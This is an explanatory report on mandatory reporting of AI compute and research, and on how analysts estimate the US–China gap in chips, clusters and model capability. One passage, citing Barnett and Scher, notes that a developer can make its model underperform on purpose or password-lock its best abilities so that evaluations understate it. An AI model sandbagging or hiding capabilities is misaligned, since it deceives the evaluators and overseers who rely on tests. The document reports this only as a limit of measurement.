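# Mandatory Reporting of AI Compute and Research as a Way to Assess International Competition

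## What would a government need to know, and what is mandatory reporting?

Under mandatory reporting of AI compute and research, companies must by law give a government specified information about the computing power they own, sell, rent or use for AI, and about the work they do with it. Companies that fail to report face a penalty. The requirement normally applies only above a threshold, which may be based on the size of a model, data center or company. A US executive order of October 2023 required such reporting mainly for safety and security, so that officials would learn of powerful models before the public did. The same information might also help a government judge how its country compares with others in AI.

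Governments already spend money and restrict trade based on beliefs about that standing. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI, and both the US and the European Union have put some $50 billion into chip manufacturing, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Safety rules depend on similar beliefs, since a legislator who thinks a rival is years behind will accept more delay at home than one who thinks the rival is level. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group note by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds dated December 2, 2026, describes a US policy still divided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing its controls on chips and compute.

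The numbers behind these choices are mostly estimates. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued against selling China one family of Nvidia chips partly because it estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the US would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) compared countries' AI computing clusters using data from Epoch AI, a research organization outside government. They warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure was opaque, and they left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

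### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialized chips. Training sets a model's internal values by passing large amounts of data through it. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Each request takes far less compute than training, but there are billions of them, and inference accounts for most AI compute, according to Sastry and colleagues.

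The basic unit is the operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step by a chip. Training runs are measured in total operations, and chip speed in operations per second. The 2023 order used both measures, with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster at its threshold, running at full speed, would need 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the model threshold. Real clusters fall short of their peak speed, so the run would take longer.

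A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so they can work on one task. The chips usually sit together in one data center, because communicating over long distances reduces efficiency. Clusters also use a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues give the example of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of recent years. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, the cluster consumes more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking.

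Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count means little. Analysts therefore convert the count into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips, as Epoch AI explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

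The unit is convenient but somewhat crude. "8-bit" refers to how precisely the chip stores each number, and newer chips gain speed by using fewer bits. IFP's range of 21 to 49 comes from counting Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at either 4-bit or 8-bit speed. Peak speed also doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, which is why Epoch AI published a separate index for inference in November 2026. These weaknesses matter most when comparing the US with China, where much of the newer hardware comes from Huawei and may perform differently from its rated speed.

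Even the world total of AI compute depends on definitions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a figure of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were in operation at that date if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

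### Four meanings of "a country's compute"

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data center in Malaysia and rents all of it to a Chinese AI developer. Which country the compute counts toward depends on what is being measured.

| Quantity | What it counts | Where the data center belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute located in a country | Chips physically inside its borders | Malaysia |
| Compute owned by its firms | Chips belonging to its companies, wherever the chips are | United States |
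| Compute usable by its firms | Chips on which its companies can run work, owned or rented | China |
| Compute used for research | The part of usable compute that goes into improving models | China, but only for the share spent on experiments and training |

Published figures differ considerably between these rows. For location, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. For ownership, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and five American hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-center fleets, over 70%. The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, so the gap between them is not a meaningful measurement,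 but a politician could quote either one as "China's share".

The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates the compute they can use. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. Adding that range to the ownership figure would raise the Chinese share of a world stock of 20 million H100e from about 5% to between 6.5% and 13%. Including rented compute would raise it further, since Epoch AI counted only chips physically moved into the country. Remote access, the use of foreign chips through a cloud service, was generally legal for Chinese customers at the time.

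Chinese companies can benefit from American chips without renting any. In a *Fortune* commentary, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argued that American leadership in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread on. A complete register of who owns which chips would not show whose models benefit from them.

In the United States too, companies own much more compute than they use for research. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned about five million H100e, more than any other company, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest goes to systems that recommend content. Epoch AI could not tell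 whether Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had more compute than OpenAI, which rents most of what it uses. The totals for each developer also combine research, training and inference, so an increase could come from serving new customers or from running more experiments.

### What counts as research activity

Research activity is the work that improves AI models. It includes experiments, the staff who run them, the compute they use, and the resulting methods and unreleased models. Compute is the easiest of these to count. Sastry and colleagues contrast it with talent, where the usual measures, such as citation counts, vary by field and favor older researchers. Methods are harder still to track, because once a developer publishes one, anyone can copy it.

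*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives a fuller list of what a government would want to know, under the question of how to measure the US lead. The list covers the number and quality of chips Chinese factories can make, the extent of smuggling, the compute, capital and staff of Chinese AI companies, and the chance that those companies obtain American models by theft, purchase or open release. Barnett and Scher point out that testing a rival's models, the obvious shortcut, could understate their abilities, because a developer can make its model underperform on purpose or lock the model's best abilities behind a password.

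People can support measuring other actors' AI capabilities without supporting a race for national advantage. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, and they consider such a race highly dangerous. But they call research into other actors' capabilities essential under every strategy they examine, including a halt.

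### Four sources of knowledge

A government can learn these things in four ways, and they differ in who chooses the question.

With voluntary disclosure, the company chooses what to publish. OpenAI published the electrical capacity of the data centers it rents, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. This disclosure is unusually helpful, but it doesn't list the chips in those data centers, and OpenAI is not required to publish future figures.

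Outside estimates start from such partial information. Epoch AI estimated about 1.7 million H100e from the 1.9 gigawatts, the specifications of Nvidia's servers and an assumption about OpenAI's mix of chips. Reported spending of $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, combined with plausible rental prices, gave a broadly similar number. For the leading developers in general, Epoch AI assigns a range to each uncertain input, samples from the ranges many times and reports a 90% interval. It acknowledges that some of the inputs involve guesswork.

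Estimates from different analysts are hard to compare. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a chip industry newsletter article, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the number of H100e per gigawatt that Epoch AI found for OpenAI, that would be about 1.3 million H100e, which is within Epoch AI's range for smuggling. But the mix of chips may be quite different from OpenAI's, and the two estimates end at different dates.

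Governments use intelligence to learn what a rival wants to hide. Barnett and Scher mention using spies, intercepting communications, tracking data centers and chips, and noticing when experts suddenly stop publishing. Satellites can find most large data centers because the buildings are huge and need a lot of power and cooling, but they cannot easily show what is inside. Sastry and colleagues note that most large data centers hold ordinary computing hardware rather than AI supercomputers, and that an owner could hide a facility underground or within another industrial site.

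Compulsory reports have an advantage over the other three because they come from the company's own records and the government decides what to ask, in which units and how often. They are limited by jurisdiction. American law cannot make a laboratory in Beijing report its experiments, but it can require an American chip maker to report its sales, or an American cloud company to report its Chinese customers. Those records contain some of what the US government wants to know about China.

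### How the proposal developed

People proposed that governments measure AI themselves before anyone proposed forcing companies to help. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) compared AI with inflation and road traffic, which governments track continuously because they make policy on them. Governments mostly relied on occasional consultations with experts to assess AI, and Whittlestone and Clark thought this was too slow.

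Assessing national competitiveness was one of several purposes of Whittlestone and Clark's plan. Think tanks and universities were already ranking countries on AI, but they lacked a government's access to national data, and their projects could be short-lived. A public body could analyze publications, track benchmark results and estimate from research papers how much compute each advance had needed. Whittlestone and Clark thought this work could help map the "global competitive landscape" in compute and AI research.

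Whittlestone and Clark did not propose mandatory reporting. In a footnote, they wrote that governments should look at what is commercially available and should not seek privileged access to a company's internal intellectual property, though some security monitoring might involve confidential exchanges with industry. This made sense while leading developers still published much of their work. By 2024, Sastry and colleagues expected those developers to disclose less about their algorithms, and cited the contrast between OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 and GPT-4. Monitoring that relies on published papers becomes much less useful once developers stop publishing the important ones.

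Sastry and colleagues moved the focus to compute, citing four properties: large clusters are detectable; chips are excludable, meaning their holder can keep others from using them; processing power is quantifiable; and a handful of companies dominate key steps of the supply chain. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are easy to copy and hard to trace.

From this they derive four ways to make AI development visible to governments: estimates from public information, required reports from cloud providers and developers, an international registry of AI chips, and technical monitoring of workloads that protects users' privacy. They judge public information too coarse on its own. Knowing where chips are and who owns them is also not enough, because most AI development uses rented chips, and it is the cloud provider that knows who rents them.

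The paper surveys options without endorsing any, and its nineteen authors disagreed about which mechanisms would be desirable. They warn that required reporting carries a serious risk, because a regulator that gathers such information in one place becomes an attractive target for spies, and a theft could give a rival the knowledge the government wanted to protect. They also regard compute as only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

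### The case for reporting, in five premises

Applied to international competition, the argument for mandatory reporting runs as follows.

1. The present picture is poor. The upper estimate of chips smuggled into China, for instance, is more than five times the lower one.
2. Companies hold the missing facts. Cloud providers often bill by the chip-hour, so they already record how much compute each customer uses.
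3. The law can reach those companies. The five largest American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.
4. Officials can combine the reports into a sound total. The same chip may appear in the records of its maker, its owner and its tenant, and someone has to avoid counting it three times.
5. Better estimates lead to better decisions.

The premises are separate, and later sections test each one. The third is especially questionable because a lead is the difference between two quantities, and a reporting law could make the American figure nearly exact while much of the Chinese figure remained an estimate.

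## How well can outsiders measure each country's AI compute?

Outsiders can tell that the United States has several times as much AI compute as China, but they disagree about the size of the gap. Published estimates of China's share of the world total range from about 5% to about 15%. The highest estimate implies that the United States has about five times as much compute as China, and the lowest implies more than ten times as much. Most of the figures come from one of three methods: estimating chip sales from company accounts, tracking shipments through customs, or cataloguing known clusters. All three work better for American companies than for Chinese ones.

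### Chip sales, worked out from revenue

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company but doesn't regularly publish how many. Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's published revenue. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's data-center division had revenue of $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from "compute" and most of the rest from networking equipment. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of the compute revenue is from hardware. It splits the revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia tells investors each quarter, and then divides each model's revenue by an average price taken from press reports and analysts.

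The H20, for example, is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. In the fiscal year that began in February 2024, it brought in about 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue, or some $13 billion. Dividing that by the reported price of $10,000 to $15,000 gives 0.9 to 1.3 million chips, and almost all of this range comes from the uncertainty in price. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated about one million for 2024.

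Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that can be used to check the method. He said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals agree to within about 2%, but the model puts too many chips in the older generation. Because a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, the model's estimate is roughly 850,000 H100e, or 7%, below Huang's figures. That shortfall is nearly as large as everything Epoch AI credits to Chinese companies, which is about one million H100e if they own 5% of 20 million. But correcting it would barely change China's percentage, which depends far more on how well analysts count the Chinese chips.

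The evidence on other chip designers is thinner. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that manages their production, so Epoch AI estimates Google's payments to Broadcom and divides them by a chip price calculated from component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one disclosure. For Huawei, it has no revenue model and combines outside analysts' volume estimates. For Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, it starts from the total units sold in the company's annual report.

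In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data, the upper end of a 90% interval is usually about twice the lower end. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in its Amazon ones.

The next step is to divide the chips among owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* data do this with company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Export controls made China's share easier to estimate, because Nvidia and its American competitor AMD designed special models to meet the rules, such as the H800, H20 and MI308X. Epoch AI assigns the vast majority of these to Chinese buyers, along with Huawei's Ascend chips. This doesn't help with other Nvidia and AMD chips that reach China through a third country.

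Three features of the data affect how to read the resulting share:

- The figure of just over 5% that Epoch AI published in April 2026 covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Chips from Cambricon and other Chinese designers are missing.
- A chip usually counts from the moment its vendor books the revenue. The buyer at that point may be a company that assembles servers, and the chip may not run for months.
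- The world total has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100e, and a later figure for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. One million H100e is almost 7% of the first total and 5% of the second.

The uncertainty intervals for two companies' compute can overlap even when it is fairly certain which company has more, because both intervals depend on the same uncertain number of Nvidia chips.

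### Customs records

Customs records are a better guide to where chips are, since a server that crosses a border should appear in both countries' statistics. Epoch AI's chip imports data, released in October 2026, combine customs records with domestic production figures. The 72% for the United States and about 10% for China come from these data.

Trade statistics were not designed to measure AI compute, and the international codes that cover AI chips also cover many other goods. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* adds up three codes that include servers, graphics processors and their parts. According to its notes, the sum may be too high, because the codes include products unrelated to AI, or too low, because some AI hardware is classified under other codes. On this measure, China and Hong Kong together imported 39% as much as the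 United States in July 2025. Epoch AI's shares imply that China has received only about 14% as much compute as the United States. The two ratios cover different periods, and one is in dollars while the other is in computing power, but the gap between them suggests that estimates of compute based on trade data depend heavily on how dollars are converted to chips.

Two countries can also record the same trade differently. In July 2025, the US recorded 2.3 times as much in imports from Taiwan under code 8471.50 as Taiwan recorded in exports to the US. Under code 8471.80, Taiwan's figure was 4.5 times the American one. But the two countries' totals across all three codes differed by only about 3%. Officials on each side most likely classified much the same goods under different codes, so an analyst who used only one of the codes would badly misjudge the trade.

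Some mismatches between countries' trade records don't cancel out. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who uses Malaysia's records instead of China's will therefore place most of those servers in Malaysia rather than China.

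### Catalogues of known clusters

A third method starts from the data centers. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched for every publicly disclosed large AI cluster. They counted systems that were on one campus, contained chips suited to training large models, and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of their time. Through automated Google searches, existing lists and a lot of manual searching, they found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 older ones. Their main sources included company announcements and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily.

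Pilz and colleagues compared countries using 470 systems. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the systems' combined performance and China had 15%. These shares are based on where the systems are located, though many of them are open to remote customers.

The catalogue covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is still broadly representative, but a country's share calculated from so small a sample is sensitive to uneven coverage. China's true share would be about 26% if the catalogue contained 10% of Chinese capacity and 20% of everyone else's, and about 8% if those coverage rates were reversed.

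The catalogue's omissions probably distort the country shares in both directions. Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute but says little about where it puts its TPUs, so the catalogue has few of them and the American share is too low. The 1% rule probably makes China's share too low. The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed about 2,000 H100s to enter the list. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes China's domestic chips as scattered among dozens of developers, and some of their clusters would be too small. Pilz and colleagues also thought that Chinese owners might have become more secretive, although they found no effect on the catalogue's coverage.

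The Federal Reserve study of February 2026 used a later version of the same catalogue, and its data show how much a few entries can change the result. China's share of catalogued performance was about 23% in December 2024 and about 18% in July 2025.

The Chinese total rose only from 349 to 359 exaflops between those dates (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second), while the American total rose by half. One addition in February 2025, which matches Colossus in size, accounts for 198 exaflops of the American increase.

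The near-standstill in China could mean that Chinese companies built almost nothing for seven months, or that they stopped announcing what they built. The second explanation seems more likely, because Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the spring of 2025, or about 400,000 chips at Epoch AI's average price. These sales support the Federal Reserve staff's description of the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

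### Sizing one data center

When an owner discloses little about a data center, analysts can still study the site from above. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) does this for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China.

Cottier and Bye began with cooling. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the equipment inside can draw. Satellite images showed nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones. The northern buildings had too few cooling towers for dense AI servers, so they excluded those buildings. The four remaining buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

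Cottier and Bye next looked for signs that the buildings were operating. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower, and another showed colored ghosts around the fans, which indicate that the blades were turning. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026, and they expect the fourth to start by December.

A building with enough cooling may still have empty racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) therefore multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported rack occupancy for the surrounding development zone. That reduces the 286 megawatts to about 217, including 170 for the three running buildings.

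Satellites can't identify the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's estimated sales at the time each building opened, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 of the older 910B, for a total of 81,000 H100e with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, so the estimate for this one campus is less certain than most of Epoch AI's worldwide sales figures. The value of 0.76 is also based on the chip's specifications rather than measured performance. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. At that rate, Horinger would have about 66,000 H100e.

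This is precise enough for comparing individual sites. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity, and it would still have eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of its interval. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The method is much less useful for estimating the national total, because most of Chinese companies' compute is in places that nobody has examined as closely. Three sites of Horinger's size would hold about 240,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of what Epoch AI credited to Chinese companies at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of what they own now.

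### Why the answers for China differ

| China's share | What the figure counts | Date | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own | All recent sales to the end of 2025 | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, other Chinese designers |
| About 10% | Chips that ended up in China, including Chinese-made ones | Since 2022, published October 2026 | Chips rented abroad, shipments that customs records miss |
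| About 15% | Performance of known large clusters in China | March 2025 | 80 to 90% of world capacity |
| About one seventh | Chips that Chinese companies can use, including rented ones | 2026 | Depends on estimates of smuggling and renting |

Much of the difference between 5% and 10% comes from definitions, since a count by final location can include smuggled chips if they appear in customs records. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would raise the ownership figure from 5% to a little over 8%. Counting chips from Chinese designers missing from the ownership data would raise it further.

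The difference between about 10% and one seventh is also mainly due to definitions, because the larger figure includes chips rented abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Subtracting almost half from one seventh leaves 7% or 8%, which is closer to the ownership figure but still above it.

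The difference in dates can explain only part of the gap between the catalogue's 15% in March 2025 and the ownership figure of 5% nine months later. Dates matter because the stock is growing fast and the Chinese share of ownership has been falling. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts the growth in computing power sold per quarter at about 2.5-fold a year, so the latest purchases dominate any running total. At Stanford HAI's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's stock would have grown about 2.4-fold in those nine months. Even if Chinese companies had bought no chips after March, their share would have fallen only to about 6%. They did buy chips, so the rest of the gap must come from differences in definitions and from the clusters missing from the catalogue.

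The catalogue's 15% and the estimate of one seventh are nearly equal, but this doesn't confirm either figure. The catalogue counts only known clusters inside China, while the estimate includes chips rented abroad.

The estimates also share much of their evidence. Epoch AI's sales data are the basis for both its ownership data and the Horinger study's mix of chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's method of converting chips to H100e. For Huawei, the sales data rely on outside analysts, so if those analysts have misjudged Huawei's output, several apparently separate estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

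### China's own total

China's National Data Administration, the government agency that oversees data policy, has also published a figure of 1,590 exaflops for the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It did not state the numerical precision of the operations it counted, so the figure can't be converted to a single number of H100s.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Blablová and Rahman. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 1,980 trillion at 8-bit, or twice as many. The conversion is then a division:

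- If the total is in 16-bit operations, 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 9.89 × 10¹⁴ gives about 1.6 million H100e.
- If it is in 8-bit operations, 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ gives about 0.8 million H100e.

That is 8% or 4% of a world stock of 20 million. The lower figure is less than Epoch AI's estimate of what Chinese companies own excluding smuggled chips, so either the official count would be incomplete or Epoch AI's estimate would be too high. The higher figure would allow for several hundred thousand chips that the ownership data omit. Other Chinese figures use yet another precision. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a national target of 300 exaflops at 32-bit precision for 2025.

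A regional figure hints at which precision the national total uses. *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (闫, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, puts Inner Mongolia's capacity at 363 exaflops in August 2026. That is about 184,000 H100e at 8-bit or 367,000 at 16-bit. Horinger had an estimated 81,000 H100e by then. Cottier and Bye think two other sites match it, and one of them, in Ulanqab, is also in Inner Mongolia. If both were that large in August, they would make up almost 90% of the regional total at 8-bit, leaving very little for the many other data centers there. The 16-bit reading fits better, provided that the regional and national figures use the same precision and that Horinger's capacity is not near the bottom of its estimated interval. The two readings of the national total differ by about 800,000 H100e, ten times Horinger's estimated capacity.

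## How well can outsiders measure AI research?

Outsiders measure research less reliably than they measure chips, because most public indicators cover only what researchers choose to publish or release. Which country is ahead also depends on the indicator. China leads in papers, citations and patents, while the United States has produced more notable models, and its best models score higher.

### Papers, patents and people

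Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024. China accounted for 17.8% of them and the United States for 7.3%. China also led in citations, with 20.6% to the United States' 12.6%. But the count covers only work in English, and 39% of the papers had no country listed. That percentage rose suddenly in 2024, the same year the American share of publications fell by three percentage points, so missing country data may explain part of the fall. If the papers with no country listed were divided among countries in the same proportions as the rest, China's share of publications would be 29% and the American share 12%.

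The United States and China are closer among the 100 most-cited papers of each year. The American count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, and the Chinese count rose from 33 to 41. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each.

A bigger problem is that citation counts now mostly compare universities. Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies only 11%, yet companies produced 92% of the notable models of 2025. Companies had 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024. Their research is unlikely to have become that much worse in two years, so they probably stopped publishing their best work.

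The patent figures look even more lopsided. Patent offices granted about 131,000 AI patents in 2024, and China's share was 74%, against 12% for the United States. But standards differ between countries, and American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, against 30% for Chinese ones. Ten years after publication, about 44% of Chinese patents still had no citations, compared with 19% of American ones. Citations are also biased, because inventors mostly cite patents from their own country.

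"AI patent" is also a broad category. Denmark's AI patents, for instance, are concentrated in wind power and other energy technology. A patent also makes an invention public, so a laboratory that wants to keep a training method secret has good reason not to apply for one.

Statistics on researchers have different weaknesses. According to Stanford HAI, the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year. If both figures are right, arrivals were at 55% of their 2017 level a year before the latest count and then fell to 11%. Analysts should rule out a change in the data before basing policy on such a sudden fall.

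Even an accurate count of arrivals would miss people who never move. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the technical team at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, appears to have studied and trained almost entirely in China.

### Counting models

Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which it selects for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation counts. In 2025 the list had 50 American models, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. The list doesn't include every model, and it counts a modest update the same as a breakthrough. OpenAI had 19 entries in 2025 and Anthropic had 7, but in March 2026 the top-ranked model was Anthropic's, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

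The compute used to train each model would be more informative, but developers increasingly keep it secret. Epoch AI estimates it from hardware and training time, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. Where neither is possible, it can infer compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Estimates based on benchmark scores can't show which country gets more performance from its compute, because they rely on an assumption about how much performance a given amount of compute produces.

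Outsiders can estimate the size of some Chinese training runs better than American ones, while the reverse is true for chips. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Epoch AI labels its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.1, 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, "Confident". It labels its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) and xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) "Speculative", and it has no estimate for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. These American figures are the ones a US reporting law could most easily supply.

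### Months behind

The most quoted indicator is the lag between American and Chinese models. To measure it, an analyst finds the date when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7.

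DeepSeek-V3.2 shows how uncertain a single lag can be. It came out on December 1, 2025 and scored 144.6, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed in April, seven and a half months earlier. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for that score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The top of the range would put DeepSeek-V3.2 about level with Grok 4, released in July, and the bottom with o3-mini, released in January. So the lag could be anywhere from five to ten months, even if the American scores were exact.

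Most of the 2026 figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that index, the leading open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed American model, had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

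The comparison is a rough proxy for China and the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But it leaves out any stronger model that a Chinese company keeps closed, and some open-weight models are American. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months further than the best Chinese open-weight model.

Lags also grow when nobody releases anything. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind in Raschka's comparison because another 29 days had passed.

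A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and that the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months. A ratio of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, and 0.8 × 5.5 gives a lag of 4.4 months. If closed models had been doubling their task length every three months, the same ratio would have meant a lag of only 2.4 months. The lag can therefore shrink because American progress has sped up, even if China has not caught up in capability.

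The measured gap between AI models depends partly on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. The private result is probably closer to the truth, because developers can tune a model to a public test and the test's questions can end up in the training data.

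Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own results, its Kimi K3 model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks. But Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 below GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

The smallest published gap comes from Stanford HAI, which reported that the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) noted in *Fortune* that this is a gap in scores on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The scores work like chess ratings, so only the difference in points has a clear meaning. With ratings near 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and the leading model would win about 56% of matches between the two. A government can learn from this which answers people prefer, but little about how well the models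 do hard research or hacking tasks, because most voters couldn't judge those answers.

### Tests by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. In an early evaluation, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was also weak in these two fields, scoring below older American models such as GPT-5 on tasks that required it to act over many steps.

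In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Later that year, CAISI compared Kimi K3 with other models on cybersecurity, partly by recording how far each got in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks in June.

DeepSeek's own estimate of V4's lag was shorter. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the company's technical paper as putting it at 3 to 6 months and comparing V4 with models such as GPT-5.2. OpenAI released the original GPT-5 in August 2025, eight months before CAISI's test, and GPT-5.2 in December. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.2 scores 152, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 157. The two models are too close, at least on that index, to say with confidence which one a rival has matched.

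| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier, 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |

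CAISI's estimate of eight months in April and Raschka's of three in December used different tests, models and definitions of the frontier, so the difference between them isn't evidence that China gained five months.

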